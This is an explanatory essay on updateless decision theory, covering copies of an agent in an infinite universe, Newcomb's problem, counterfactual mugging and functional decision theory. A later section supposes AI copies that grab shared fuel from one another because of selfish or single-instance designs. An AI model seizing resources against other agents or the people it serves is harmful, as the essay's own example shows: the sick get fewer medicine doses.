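# Updateless decision theory and copies of an agent in an infinite universe

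## Agents with copies and the choice they share

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice, proposed by the computer engineer Wei Dai, for agents whose decisions may take effect in more than one place. An agent that follows UDT looks for the rule of behaviour that, before observing anything, it would have wanted its program to follow everywhere the program runs. If space is infinite and matter lies in it at random, then other physical systems far beyond the reach of any telescope are probably running the same program on the same observations. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, finds it plausible on standard physical theory that the universe holds infinitely many near-duplicates of any given person. An agent with exact copies makes a single choice that many bodies carry out. This raises the questions of what a program should do if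 it runs in many places, and what goes wrong if its designers thought it ran in only one.

### Acts, evidence and policies

Decision theorists usually start from expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* treats as the orthodox account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent lists the acts open to it and the states the world might be in. Each pairing of an act with a state yields an outcome, and the agent assigns each outcome a utility, a number that measures how much it prefers that outcome to the others. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the act. Under the theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

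The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather, because the walker stays dry but encumbered. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. The theory doesn't require utilities to be selfish. Someone may prefer giving money to charity over spending it on dinners, and this freedom matters a good deal once an agent has copies.

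Agents also learn by updating, which means replacing the probability of a state with its probability given what they have observed. To extend the example with invented figures, suppose the morning sky is clear before 20% of rainy afternoons and 80% of dry ones. On a clear morning, the walker's probability of rain falls from 0.6 to about 0.27 and leaving the umbrella is worth about 7.3, so the walker leaves it. On an overcast morning, the probability rises to about 0.86 and leaving the umbrella is worth about 1.4, so the walker takes it.

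The walker could instead have chosen a policy the night before. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and here there are four. Always taking the umbrella is worth 5 and never taking it 4, as before. Taking it only on clear mornings is worth 3, and taking it only on overcast ones is worth 6. The last is the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility judged before any observation, and it prescribes the same actions that the updating walker takes. The two methods agree because what the walker does on clear mornings does not affect the outcome on overcast ones. They can disagree when an agent's actions in one situation affect how it fares in another, as can easily happen when the agent has copies.

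### Copies, and which one "I" am

A copy here means another physical instance of the same decision program, wherever it is and however it arose. Two instances of a chess program on different phones are copies even while they play different games. Indistinguishable copies also share their memories and observations, so none can tell which one it is. For example, two machines might load the same backup in identical windowless rooms.

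Such machines would have self-locating uncertainty, meaning they would not know which of several instances they are. This uncertainty can persist even in someone who knows all the facts about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) describes the standard example, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Two gods know every truth about their world, including that one god throws manna from the tallest mountain and the other throws thunderbolts from the coldest, yet neither knows which god he is. Ordinary people are rarely in this state, because each fits some description that nobody else does, so philosophers have to invent peculiar examples, such as a universe with two mirror-image halves. An infinite universe with exact copies of an agent would provide a natural example, since every description the agent could give of itself and its surroundings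 would fit its copies too.

The usual rule for updating, conditionalization, also causes problems here because it never lowers the probability of anything the agent has become certain of. This works for a fixed fact such as the atomic number of lead, but a professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon will have to give up that certainty within the hour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general consensus that the rule needs some amendment for self-locating beliefs, though not on which amendment. An agent that learns which copy it is may therefore learn something important to its choice without learning anything new about the world, and it is not obvious how it should use that information.

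Desires can also be self-locating. Indexical values involve "me", "here" or "now", so they refer to different things for different copies. If two copies each want to lead, they would state their desire in the same words, but they cannot both satisfy it. By contrast, a desire that Ann should lead has the same object whoever has it.

Indexical values can also make the act an agent chooses differ from the policy it would have chosen beforehand. A comment below Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* describes an egoist who will soon become two people, one of whom will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist prefers the second option, because both people will be its future selves. Afterwards, the copy with the choice cares only about its own pleasure and takes the single unit. Its preference changes without any mistake about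 the facts, because the egoist's concern for "me" has narrowed from two people to one. An egoist who foresaw this would want to become some other kind of agent first. It is therefore not reflectively consistent, meaning that by its own standards it would want to change its values or its decision rule.

### The exact twin

Decision theorists disagree about what copies should do even when no one's values change. They argue over a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which two players sit in separate rooms, and each can either keep a small sum or have a much larger sum sent to the other. Keeping the small sum makes a player richer by that amount whatever the other does, yet both are better off if both send than if both keep. The players are exact twins, two copies of one deterministic program with the same inputs, and each wants money only for itself. Nothing passes between the rooms, so neither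 can cause the other's choice, but their choices always match because they run the same program on the same inputs.

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Its choice does not affect its twin's, so it assigns a probability to the twin's sending and holds that probability constant while comparing the two acts. Keeping then has the higher expected utility, whatever the probability is. An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility, counting the act itself as evidence. If it supposes that it sends, it should expect that its twin has sent too, so it sends. Two EDT twins each receive the large sum, while two CDT twins each receive the small one.

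The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, which takes the causal side, calls the cooperative act auspicious but not efficacious, meaning that it is a good sign about what the twin does but has no influence on it. On this view, a sensible person wants good outcomes rather than signs of them. Gibbard and Harper drew this distinction in 1978 by measuring an act's value as news separately from its efficacy in reaching the agent's goals.

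In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the box and a thousand dollars in plain view. The box holds a million dollars if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) argues that this problem and the prisoner's dilemma are fundamentally the same. Lewis pointed out that the best way to predict what a person will do is to make a replica of the person, put it in a replica of the predicament and see what it does. A predictor who works this way has made a copy of the agent, so the agent facing the boxes is in a prisoner's dilemma with that copy.

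Lewis stayed with CDT. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thought Lewis should have yielded to his own points, and he moved the twin far enough away to make the case much more like the cosmological one. Leslie imagined an exact double in the other half of the universe. If he throws a stone, the double throws one too, so he can have a bird killed there just by throwing a stone suitably here. He called this relation "quasi-causing". He granted that it is not causation, but held it to be "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done".

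The main disagreement between EDT and CDT here is over which possibilities an agent should compare. A defender of EDT can object that the CDT calculation gives weight to a case in which one twin sends and the other keeps, which cannot occur if the twins are exact copies of a deterministic program. A defender of CDT can answer that deliberation always considers things that will not happen, since every option but one goes unchosen, and that the purpose of deliberating is to find out what the act would bring about. This reply seems fair, though limited.

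Someone who is neither twin, and so can't call either of them "me", can still point out that exact copies could both send, whether or not they do, but that one could not send while the other keeps.

The two camps disagree about which act is rational, but they mostly agree about which disposition or program to choose beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a follower of CDT may think it rational to cultivate, ahead of time, a disposition to take only the opaque box, while still holding that taking only that box is irrational when the moment comes. Similarly, if someone can set the twins' program before a machine copies it, setting it to "send" causes both twins to send, so CDT favours that setting.

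A CDT agent cannot use this solution with distant copies in an infinite universe, because the copies arose separately, by coincidence, and so did their designers. No one person's act could ever have caused both programs to cooperate. A designer who follows CDT faces the same problem with the distant designer as one twin faces with the other.

An agent who is convinced that her copies will choose as she does may still not know what to do. *Simulation argument meets decision theory* describes a woman at a computer who can press "sim" or "not sim". If she presses "sim", the computer creates a thousand copies of her, each in a situation she could not distinguish from her own. The original gets a utility of 1 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", a copy gets 0.2 and 0.1, and each cares only about her own utility. "Sim" therefore gives her 0.1 more whether she is the original or a copy. But if she presses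 it, so do 1,000 others, and she should expect about 0.2 if she thinks she is equally likely to be any of the 1,001. If she presses "not sim", there are no copies, so she must be the original and gets 0.9. Yet a woman who cared only about the original would have planned before the game to press "sim", for 1 instead of 0.9. The answer depends on the decision rule, on how she spreads her probability over the original and the copies, and on whom she counts as herself.

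### What a conflict between copies would require

A designer who believes that a program will run in only one place can make two kinds of error. The first is to give it a goal such as "Get as much as possible for me", which is definite for a solitary agent but becomes a different goal in each copy. The second is to give it a model of the world that may not allow for a second instance of the agent. A commenter below *Where do selfish values come from?* argues that AIXI, an idealised mathematical design for a learning agent, has an extreme form of this defect: it cannot find itself or a copy of itself in any world it considers, because it considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. Such an agent might treat its copy as part of its surroundings or as a rival, and either way would miss that the two choose together.

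Whether any of this leads to conflict depends on three claims that are easy to confuse. One is that copies exist. This is trivially true of software that someone has installed twice. For copies that nobody made, it depends on how large space is and how matter is distributed in it.

The claim that copies can affect one another is a separate one, and it could mean two things. It could mean that one copy can send the other a signal, a gift or a weapon. Copies far enough apart cannot do this, because each lies outside the other's observable region, the finite part of space from which light has had time to reach an observer. It could also mean only that their choices match, as the twins' do, which requires no contact. Matching choices are enough for Leslie's stone-throwing but not for a fight. If neither copy can reach the other and each cares only about what happens nearby, the match between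 their choices doesn't affect how well either does.

The remaining claim is that their values or their world models put them in conflict. Exact copies may or may not be in conflict. If the twins in the separate rooms had cared about the total amount of money, whoever held it, sending would have been the better act whatever the other did. CDT and EDT would have agreed, and there would have been no dilemma. The dilemma arose because each twin cared about their own money. Copies that share an impersonal goal can still get in each other's way if each believes it is the only one, but better information could fix that failure to coordinate. Copies with indexical values can know everything about their situation and still want incompatible things.

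## How updateless decision theory chooses for every copy at once

Copies could avoid some of these conflicts if their program treated its choice as its output everywhere it runs, not as the act of one body. Dai (2009) described such a program in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The post set out what became the first version of updateless decision theory, though the name came later (*Timeline of decision theory*).

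### From input to output

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. It must return another string, Y, as its decision. The question is what S should be, so saying that the algorithm should choose Y by running S doesn't answer it.

The algorithm compares possible outputs by working out what would happen if S returned each one on input X. A program "calls" another when it gives it an input and uses the output. Every program that calls S with input X receives the same Y, so anyone who knows the rest of such a program can work out what it does next. Dai also counts effects on programs that call something logically tied to S, such as a differently written routine that always gives the same output, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output.

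Updateless decision theory also treats the physical world as a program. A world program describes everything that happens in a universe, and it calls S with X wherever a brain or a computer runs S on X. An agent that doesn't know which program describes its universe can list all the candidates it cares about. A complete run of one candidate is an execution history. A function U represents the agent's preferences by assigning a utility to every combination E of execution histories, with one history for each candidate.

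For each possible output Y, the agent estimates P_Y(E), the probability that the histories in E would occur if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y that makes this sum, taken over every E, as large as possible:

Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

The sum is simpler if what the agent wants in one candidate world doesn't depend on what happens in the others. The agent can then give each world a fixed weight, calculate the expected utility of Y within each world, and add up the weighted results. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) restated the theory more formally and noted that the theory's definition doesn't specify how the agent gets its probabilities.

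### Two calls, one output

Suppose two identical pump houses drain a flooded valley, each controlled by a copy of S. The copies have the same memories and see the same dials, so both receive the input X. Each can open its valve or leave it shut. If both open their valves, the valley drains, which is worth 10. If both leave them shut, the valley drains slowly, which is worth 6. If only one opens its valve, a pipe bursts, which is worth 0. The world program calls S with X to set the first valve, calls S with X again to set the second, then computes the result.

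| First valve | Second valve | Utility | Probability if S returns "open" | Probability if S returns "shut" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Open | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Shut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut | Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shut | Shut | 6 | 0 | 1 |

"Open" is worth 10 and "shut" is worth 6, so S returns "open" and both valves open. The burst pipe doesn't affect the choice, because one program can't return two different outputs on the same input. A CDT agent instead assigns a fixed probability q to the other valve opening. Opening is then worth 10q and staying shut is worth 6(1 − q), so the agent opens its valve only if q is above 0.375. If two CDT copies each expect the other to stay shut, both stay shut and both expectations are correct. They get 6 units of utility instead of 10, even though they want the same thing.

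The UDT agent never had to settle which pump house it was in. A commenter in *Our best ideas for decision-making under indexical uncertainty* explains that this is because UDT identifies "you" with the abstract algorithm behind your decisions, and there is only one such algorithm, however many machines run it. cousin_it (2010), in *Another attempt to explain UDT*, put the idea more boldly: "You're all your copies at once." Each machine still has a location, but the agent can ignore it because it doesn't affect which output has the highest sum. The distance between the machines doesn't appear in the calculation either, so the second pump house could be across the valley or far outside the observable region of the first.

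If each pump house had a number painted on its wall, the copies would receive different inputs and could return different outputs. The first version of UDT chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai later replaced it with UDT1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once.

For the twins in separate rooms, suppose that keeping gives a player $10 and sending gives the other player $100. If U measures the total money, sending is worth 200 and keeping 20. If U measures only the money in the left-hand room, sending is still better, by 100 to 10, because the copy on the right returns the same output as the copy on the left. But U cannot measure "money for me", because it assigns numbers to whole histories, and a history contains a left-hand room and a right-hand room but doesn't mark either player as "me". So the twins cooperate under UDT partly because it takes into account that their outputs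 match, and partly because it excludes the desire for "money for me" that caused the dilemma.

A second commenter in the same exchange doubted that the theory escapes every difficulty about location. In the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver can't remember whether he has already passed the first exit. The probability that he is at the second exit depends on how likely he was to drive past the first, so it depends on the decision it is supposed to guide. UDT doesn't use a probability for where he is, but it does need weights for different worlds, and the commenter wondered whether a similar problem could arise for those. It doesn't arise when the weights are fixed and the list of worlds is known, as in the pump example. Proving that it never arises would require an account of where the weights come from.

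### Learning without updating

In this formula the agent never updates on X, so it may seem to ignore evidence. A commenter on cousin_it's post objected that a blackjack player gains nothing by thinking about the cards drawn in other universes.

UDT lets an agent ignore any world where nothing calls S with X or depends on what S would return on X, because that world adds the same amount to the sum for every Y. The walker deciding about an umbrella on a clear morning can therefore ignore all the overcast mornings. With the figures used earlier, clear mornings before rain have a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and clear mornings before dry afternoons have a weight of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Taking the umbrella adds 5 × 0.44 = 2.2 to the sum and leaving it adds 10 × 0.32 = 3.2, so the walker leaves it, as before. Updating would have divided both figures by 0.44, which can't change their order.

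Dai's demonstration uses an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on its accuracy. If it picks the outputs with the best average score over every possible order of draws, it says 1/2 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, which are the same answers that ordinary updating gives.

### Counterfactual mugging

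In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov (2009) devised a case in which UDT and ordinary updating lead to different choices. Omega, an honest being who is very good at predicting choices, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

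Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing. Yet before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected gain of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and refusing had none. Someone who knew about the game in advance could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying cheaper than refusing, but Nesov's agent learns of the game only after the toss.

In the world program for this case, the tails world calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is "pay". The heads world runs Omega's prediction of what S returns on the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay". Each world has a weight of one half, and keeps it after the coin lands. Returning "pay" on "tails" therefore affects both worlds. If Omega always predicts correctly, it is worth $4,950, so the UDT agent pays. If Omega's predictions are correct with probability a, paying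 is worth 5,000a − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − a), so paying is better whenever a is above 0.505.

According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay when Omega asks, although both would have agreed to beforehand. Sending money to its twin gives an EDT agent good news, but paying Omega doesn't, because the agent already knows that the coin landed tails and that it won't receive the $10,000. So an agent can recognise the link between matching choices and still refuse to pay.

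Conversely, a CDT agent that never updated would still keep the small sum when playing with its twin. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that updatelessness makes no difference in a game where each player makes one choice without observing anything first, even if the players are twins. UDT combines two separate ideas. It counts every place that depends on the program's output, and it keeps the weights those places had before the agent observed anything.

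A follower of CDT might still pay. If Omega predicts by running a copy of the agent on the input "tails", then an agent whom Omega asks for $100 can't tell whether it is the original or the copy inside the prediction. Suppose it thinks each is equally likely and wants the original to get money whichever one it is. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950 under CDT, because the copy's answer causes Omega to hand over the prize.

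This works only if Omega runs a copy of the agent. If Omega instead proves a theorem about what the agent's program returns, there is no copy that the agent could be. cousin_it notes that UDT treats both cases alike, because it takes into account any computation that provably gives the same answer as the agent's. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that, for a broad class of theories of self-locating belief, CDT fails to recommend the only ex ante optimal policy in at least one simple problem.

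In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) defends paying on philosophical grounds. AlephNeil argues that someone who sees no difference in principle between themselves and a functionally identical automaton should treat Omega's prediction as another of their own moves. The heads world and the tails world then each contain a move by the same player with the same information, and the player should choose the move with the best average result.

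*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent card game that doesn't need a fantastic predictor. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she has a Low card, showing it reduces her loss to zero. But if Bob knows that she always shows Low cards, he can infer from her silence that the card is High, and she loses a full dollar. Always staying silent costs her 25 cents every time, while showing Low cards costs her 50 cents on average. If Alice updates on seeing a Low card, she will want to show it, so she can't keep the secret she would have wanted to keep before the draw.

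However, paying Omega is right only under some priors. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent starts with a probability p of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent makes the same calculation even after meeting Omega, because it still gives the worlds with No-mega their original weight.

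Another participant thought it was obviously wrong to rely on an old prior when a better-informed one was available. He withdrew the point once he saw that an answer to Omega could also have effects in worlds without Omega, where someone else was predicting it. His reply explains why the agent can't ignore No-mega's worlds, but it won't persuade someone who sees no reason to care about worlds they know aren't real.

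This last disagreement may not arise in a very large universe. Nesov stipulated that the coin lands the same way in nearly all the branches that quantum mechanics might allow, so that the prize would be only counterfactual. But suppose space is large enough to contain agents with the same program and the same past up to the toss, that some of them see heads, and that an Omega deals with each of them. Paying here would then correlate with real prizes elsewhere. An EDT agent that cared about those distant winners would have a reason to pay even after updating on tails. UDT gives the same answer whether the heads world is a distant place or only a possibility, provided it has the same weight in both cases.

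### What the theory takes as given

A UDT agent needs access to its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols. That access makes the question of what else depends on its choice a well-defined mathematical problem. Humans have no such access, and *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists as an open problem how they should reason about the links between their own decisions and other people's.

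The probabilities P_Y come from what Dai called a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that somehow estimates the consequences of each output. This was easy in the pump example, but a realistic world program would take far too long to run. A deeper difficulty is that what S returns on X is a mathematical fact, so "S returns Y on X" is false for every Y except one, in the same way that "7 is even" is false. The agent has to estimate what would happen if a mathematical falsehood were true, and Dai's list includes the question of how to define such suppositions.

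An agent can also do worse by learning too much mathematics. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has far less computing power than the agent, so the agent can calculate what the predictor must have predicted. The content of the opaque box then no longer seems to depend on the agent's choice, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this by reasoning about the agent's program, and leaves the opaque box empty. Dai explained in a later comment below cousin_it's post that UDT is not updateless about logical facts. Making it updateless about them seems the obvious remedy, but how to do that without causing other problems remains an open question.

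The agent's designers must also supply U and the list of world programs. Dai described translating preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs as a major open problem, alongside mathematical uncertainty. U also has to work without any term for "me". *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations. If every world program on the list called S only once, the formula would not account for the second pump house and would give the pump controller no reason to coordinate.

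### Functional decision theory, and Dai's doubts

Yudkowsky and Soares developed a closely related theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. For exact copies, UDT rests on the same idea. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls FDT a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, which also linked an agent's choice to the choices of its copies but "made the mistake of conditioning on observations", according to MIRI's *New paper* (2017).

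Dai has become less confident in that idea. In 2023, he recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems together: reasoning about one's own location, counterfactual mugging, Newcomb's problem and cooperation with a twin. By then he was "really not sure" whether UDT was on the right track, and he thought most of the problems on his list were wide open.

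One of them concerns mixed populations. Suppose nine in ten agents follow UDT, the rest follow CDT, and random pairs play the game with $10 and $100 without knowing which kind of agent they face. The UDT agents send, because they would get only $10 each if they all kept the small sum, and they receive $90 on average. The CDT agents also receive $90 on average, and they keep their own $10. A CDT agent would therefore not want to become a UDT agent, and Dai asked on what basis one could then call UDT the better theory.

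A commenter replied that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that their choices are linked to yours, much as you benefit from cheating when nobody suspects it. This seems to explain the problem correctly, but it doesn't tell a UDT agent how to recognise the cheats. Exact copies don't face the problem, because an agent that returned something different on the same input would not be running the same program.

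Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post was more optimistic and argued that later work on learning agents had largely vindicated the intuition behind UDT, though not any of the attempts to formalise it. Dai was reluctant to become more confident based on an approach that was still at an early stage.

He put indexical values first on his list. He wrote that UDT "solves" the reflective inconsistency of such values by implicitly assuming that the agent has none, although humans seem to have them. People who build an AI usually want it to help them in particular, not their counterparts in a distant region who are giving the same instructions to a copy of it. They would have to express that wish in a function that can't use any fact the two groups share to distinguish "us" from "them".

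## How an AI designed as the only one could fight its copies

People who expect their AI to be the only one of its kind can tell it to "help the people who built you" without saying who those people are. If other people build a second machine that runs the same program, the two machines will try to help different people. If both can reach the same resources, each has a reason to take them from the other.

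No single author seems to have set out this argument in full. Its parts come from Dai's posts, the discussions below them, and *Anthropic decision theory* (2011), a paper on how copies of an agent should decide. The argument is that a designer who assumes a program will run in only one place leaves something out of it. The omission makes no difference while the assumption holds, but in a world with copies it can set each copy against the others, even if the designer meant no harm and every machine works as planned.

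### Where the assumption enters

A designer who takes the agent to be alone would give it a world program, its model of the world, that calls S only once, for the machine under construction, and represents everything else by fixed routines and chances. The agent would then treat the behaviour of a second machine running S as independent of S's output. It might still discover that the other machine runs S, because the design in *Towards a New Decision Theory* also takes account of routines that are logically equivalent to S. If its "mathematical intuition" were good enough, the agent could in principle inspect the other machine's code and recognise it as its own.

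People disagree about how badly AIXI suffers from this. The commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* who said that AIXI cannot find itself in any world also said that its computable versions have a similar problem, because to model themselves they would have to be exponentially larger than they are. Another participant objected that a hypothesis might include the actions that AIXI determines without including AIXI itself. The first commenter conceded that their claim was an oversimplification and agreed that the answer depends on how AIXI and its situation are specified.

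The assumption can also enter through the word "me". In the same discussion, someone compares a person's concern for themselves to a file offset, a number that specifies how far into a file a computer should look. The offset leads to the right data as long as it is used on the same computer, even if the owner moves that computer to another city, but it leads to something else on a computer with different files. "Me" in a utility function works similarly, because copying the program copies the reference but not the thing it referred to.

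*Anthropic decision theory* uses two nationalists to show how agents with the same stated goal can conflict. Both believe "my country right or wrong", but they live in different countries, so they disagree once each replaces "my country" with its name. Copies that want "everything to me!" disagree in the same way once each replaces "me" with its serial number, while copies devoted to an impersonal cause still agree. A designer who plans for only one machine has no reason to check for this conflict, because "me" and the machine's serial number then refer to the same object.

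Values that narrow with experience are a less obvious case. Dai describes an agent that starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. If the agent has no copies, the only versions of itself it stops caring about are ones that might have existed but didn't, but if it has copies, some of those versions are real. Suppose two copies wake in identical rooms, each caring about both. They open their doors, and one sees the number 1 painted outside while the other sees 2. Each then stops caring what happens to the other, even though neither has learned anything bad about the other.

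### A contest over ten units

Suppose two copies of a program reach a store of 10 units of fuel. Each must share or grab without seeing what the other does. If only one grabs, it gets 9 units and spills 1. If both grab, they destroy most of the fuel. Two machines on one site could easily end up in this situation, though copies that arose far apart may never meet.

| First copy | Second copy | First copy gets | Second copy gets | Total |
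|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | Share | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Share | Grab | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Grab | Share | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Grab | Grab | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose first that each copy wants fuel only for itself and takes the other's act as fixed. A CDT agent would do this, and so would an agent that mistook its copy for part of the environment. If the other copy grabs with probability q, sharing yields an average of 5(1 − q) units and grabbing yields 9(1 − q) + q. Grabbing is better by 4 − 3q, which is at least 1, so both copies grab. Each gets 1 unit when it could have had 5. Predicting the other copy more accurately wouldn't help, because grabbing is better for every value of q.

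Suppose the copies are just as selfish, but each understands that the other runs the same program on the same input. One copy can't grab while the other shares, so they get either 5 units each by sharing or 1 unit each by grabbing. An agent that compares those two results shares, even though it still doesn't care at all about the other copy's fuel. A follower of CDT will reply, as with the twins, that sharing is only evidence that the other copy will share. That is an objection to the agent's reasoning, but it doesn't give the copies a reason to fight.

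A UDT agent with impartial values shares, because sharing gives a total of 10 and grabbing gives 2. As with the twins, an agent with impartial values would share even without UDT, since sharing raises the total whatever the other copy does.

This holds only if each copy values fuel in the other's tank. Suppose both copies want medicine for the sick, no matter which machine makes it, and each unit of fuel makes one dose. If each copy's world model has room for only one instance of the program, each may mistake the other for an unfamiliar machine that will waste the fuel. Each copy then values only the fuel it gets itself, so its payoffs are the same as a selfish agent's, and it grabs. The sick receive 2 doses instead of 10.

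The fights came from selfish values combined with a decision rule that ignores that the copies act alike, or from a mistake about what the other machine was. Being indistinguishable does not by itself cause conflict. In the second version of the contest, it saves the selfish copies because it guarantees that their acts match.

An onlooker might find it hard to tell which of these had happened. One commenter on Dai's post asks whether people really have selfish values, or have impartial values and falsely assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. The commenter also imagines a machine that is trying to maximise staples but makes paperclips, because it is stuck with the belief that making paperclips maximises staples. The engineers of two fighting AIs could try to find out by showing each machine the other's code. The medicine makers would then stop fighting, but selfish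 machines that noticed the code matched their own might stop too, so a truce wouldn't prove that their values were impartial.

### One unit for me or two for the other

Copies can't benefit from acting alike if only one of them has anything to decide. For example, the egoist described earlier is about to become two people, one of whom will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other.

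Suppose that before the copying, the egoist thinks it is equally likely to become either person. It then expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units from a rule of taking the single unit, and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit from a rule of giving the other person two units. After the copying, the person with the choice gets 1 unit by taking and nothing by giving, so it takes. Its preference has reversed, and the two people together get 1 unit instead of 2.

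The conflict depends on the offer going to only one of them. If both received it at the same moment in identical rooms, their choices would match. Taking would bring each 1 unit and giving would bring each 2, so even a selfish person who knew their choices would match would give. In the original case, the recipient learns from the offer which of the two it is, and from then on their interests differ.

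Even under CDT, an egoist that foresaw this would sacrifice up to half a unit to make each of its two successors care about both of them, instead of only about what is good "for me".

### Three designs for a selfish agent

Dai wanted to understand human selfishness, so he looked to AI design for ways an agent could be selfish. He thought building such an AI would probably be a bad idea. He drew three possible designs from the theory of the time.

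A perception-based agent, such as AIXI, has a utility function that depends only on what it perceives. In a commenter's example, someone who cares about the ducks in a pond near their childhood home wants there to be ducks, even if they never see them. If they cared only about their own perception of ducks, they could take a drug that made them see ducks and be satisfied. Each copy of a perception-based agent has its own stream of perceptions, so each has its own goal.

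A self-describing agent has a fixed utility function about the world, as UDT requires. When its designers create it, they write a detailed description of the agent into that function, and from then on the agent favours whatever fits the description.

The remaining design is the narrowing agent, which stops caring about anyone who hasn't seen what it has seen.

The perception-based and narrowing designs are not reflectively consistent. Dai's reason was that both kinds of agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and the copying case shows the same fault without a predictor. The self-describing agent avoids this fault because it ranks the possible histories the same way before and after any observation. However, Dai thought this design could not apply to humans, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The commenter with the file offset answered that people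 don't need a description, since a brain can point to the person it is in. This seems a reasonable account of how people manage, but a pointer's reference changes when someone makes a copy.

Dai also considered what a selfish agent would do on discovering the problem. A narrowing AI would judge the matter by its current values, and would freeze them by turning itself into a self-describing agent. If the two copies in numbered rooms do this before they open their doors, each will always care about both, which prevents a rivalry. If they wait until they have read the numbers, one will always favour the occupant of room 1 and the other the occupant of room 2. Both would then be reflectively consistent and never want to change, so their rivalry would be permanent.

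A human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind their values to an earlier state. Dai pointed out that someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. A human might also keep their inconsistent values to avoid making decisions in too alien a way. Dai did not choose between these options and concluded only that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

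Freezing also assumes that the description fits only one thing. In an infinite universe, a description such as "the machine with this code and these memories, in a room like this" fits every indistinguishable copy, so the utility function needs a rule for multiple matches. It could add or average their payoffs. In the contest over fuel, sharing gives a total of 10 and an average of 5, while grabbing gives a total of 2 and an average of 1. In the copying case, if the description fits both people, giving yields a total of 2 and an average of 1, while taking yields a total of 1 and an average of 0.5. Under either rule, an agent that its designers meant to be selfish treats its copies as well as it treats itself.

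The designers might not have thought to include a rule. If they were sure that only one thing would match, they might have written a search that stops at the first match. Every copy would then work for whichever instance the search found first, which would depend only on the order in which the program lists the parts of the world.

A more precise description can also have odd results. Suppose both copies have a utility function that counts only fuel for the occupant of room 1, and each can read the number on its door. The best policy is for the copy in room 1 to grab and the copy in room 2 to share, because room 1 then gets nine units instead of five. The copy in room 2 gets nothing, but this is the best possible result by its own values, so the two copies are not in conflict, even though only the one in room 1 looks selfish.

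### Whether UDT can represent a selfish agent

The common claim that UDT rules out selfishness is true of indexical selfishness, such as the twins' desire for "money for me", but UDT does not have to value all copies equally. It can favour the occupant of room 1 by as much as the designer likes. It can't represent a preference for the occupant of whichever room the agent finds itself in, because that preference would give the same history two different utilities.

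An agent that wanted to use UDT and still take the single unit of pleasure could try defining its values after receiving the offer. Its utility function would count only the pleasure of people who had received such an offer. A complete history includes who received one, so UDT can use this function, and it recommends taking the unit. But this is a strange kind of selfishness, because if someone else receives a similar offer next week, the function counts that person's pleasure as much as the agent's own. A selfish person would probably hesitate to adopt it.

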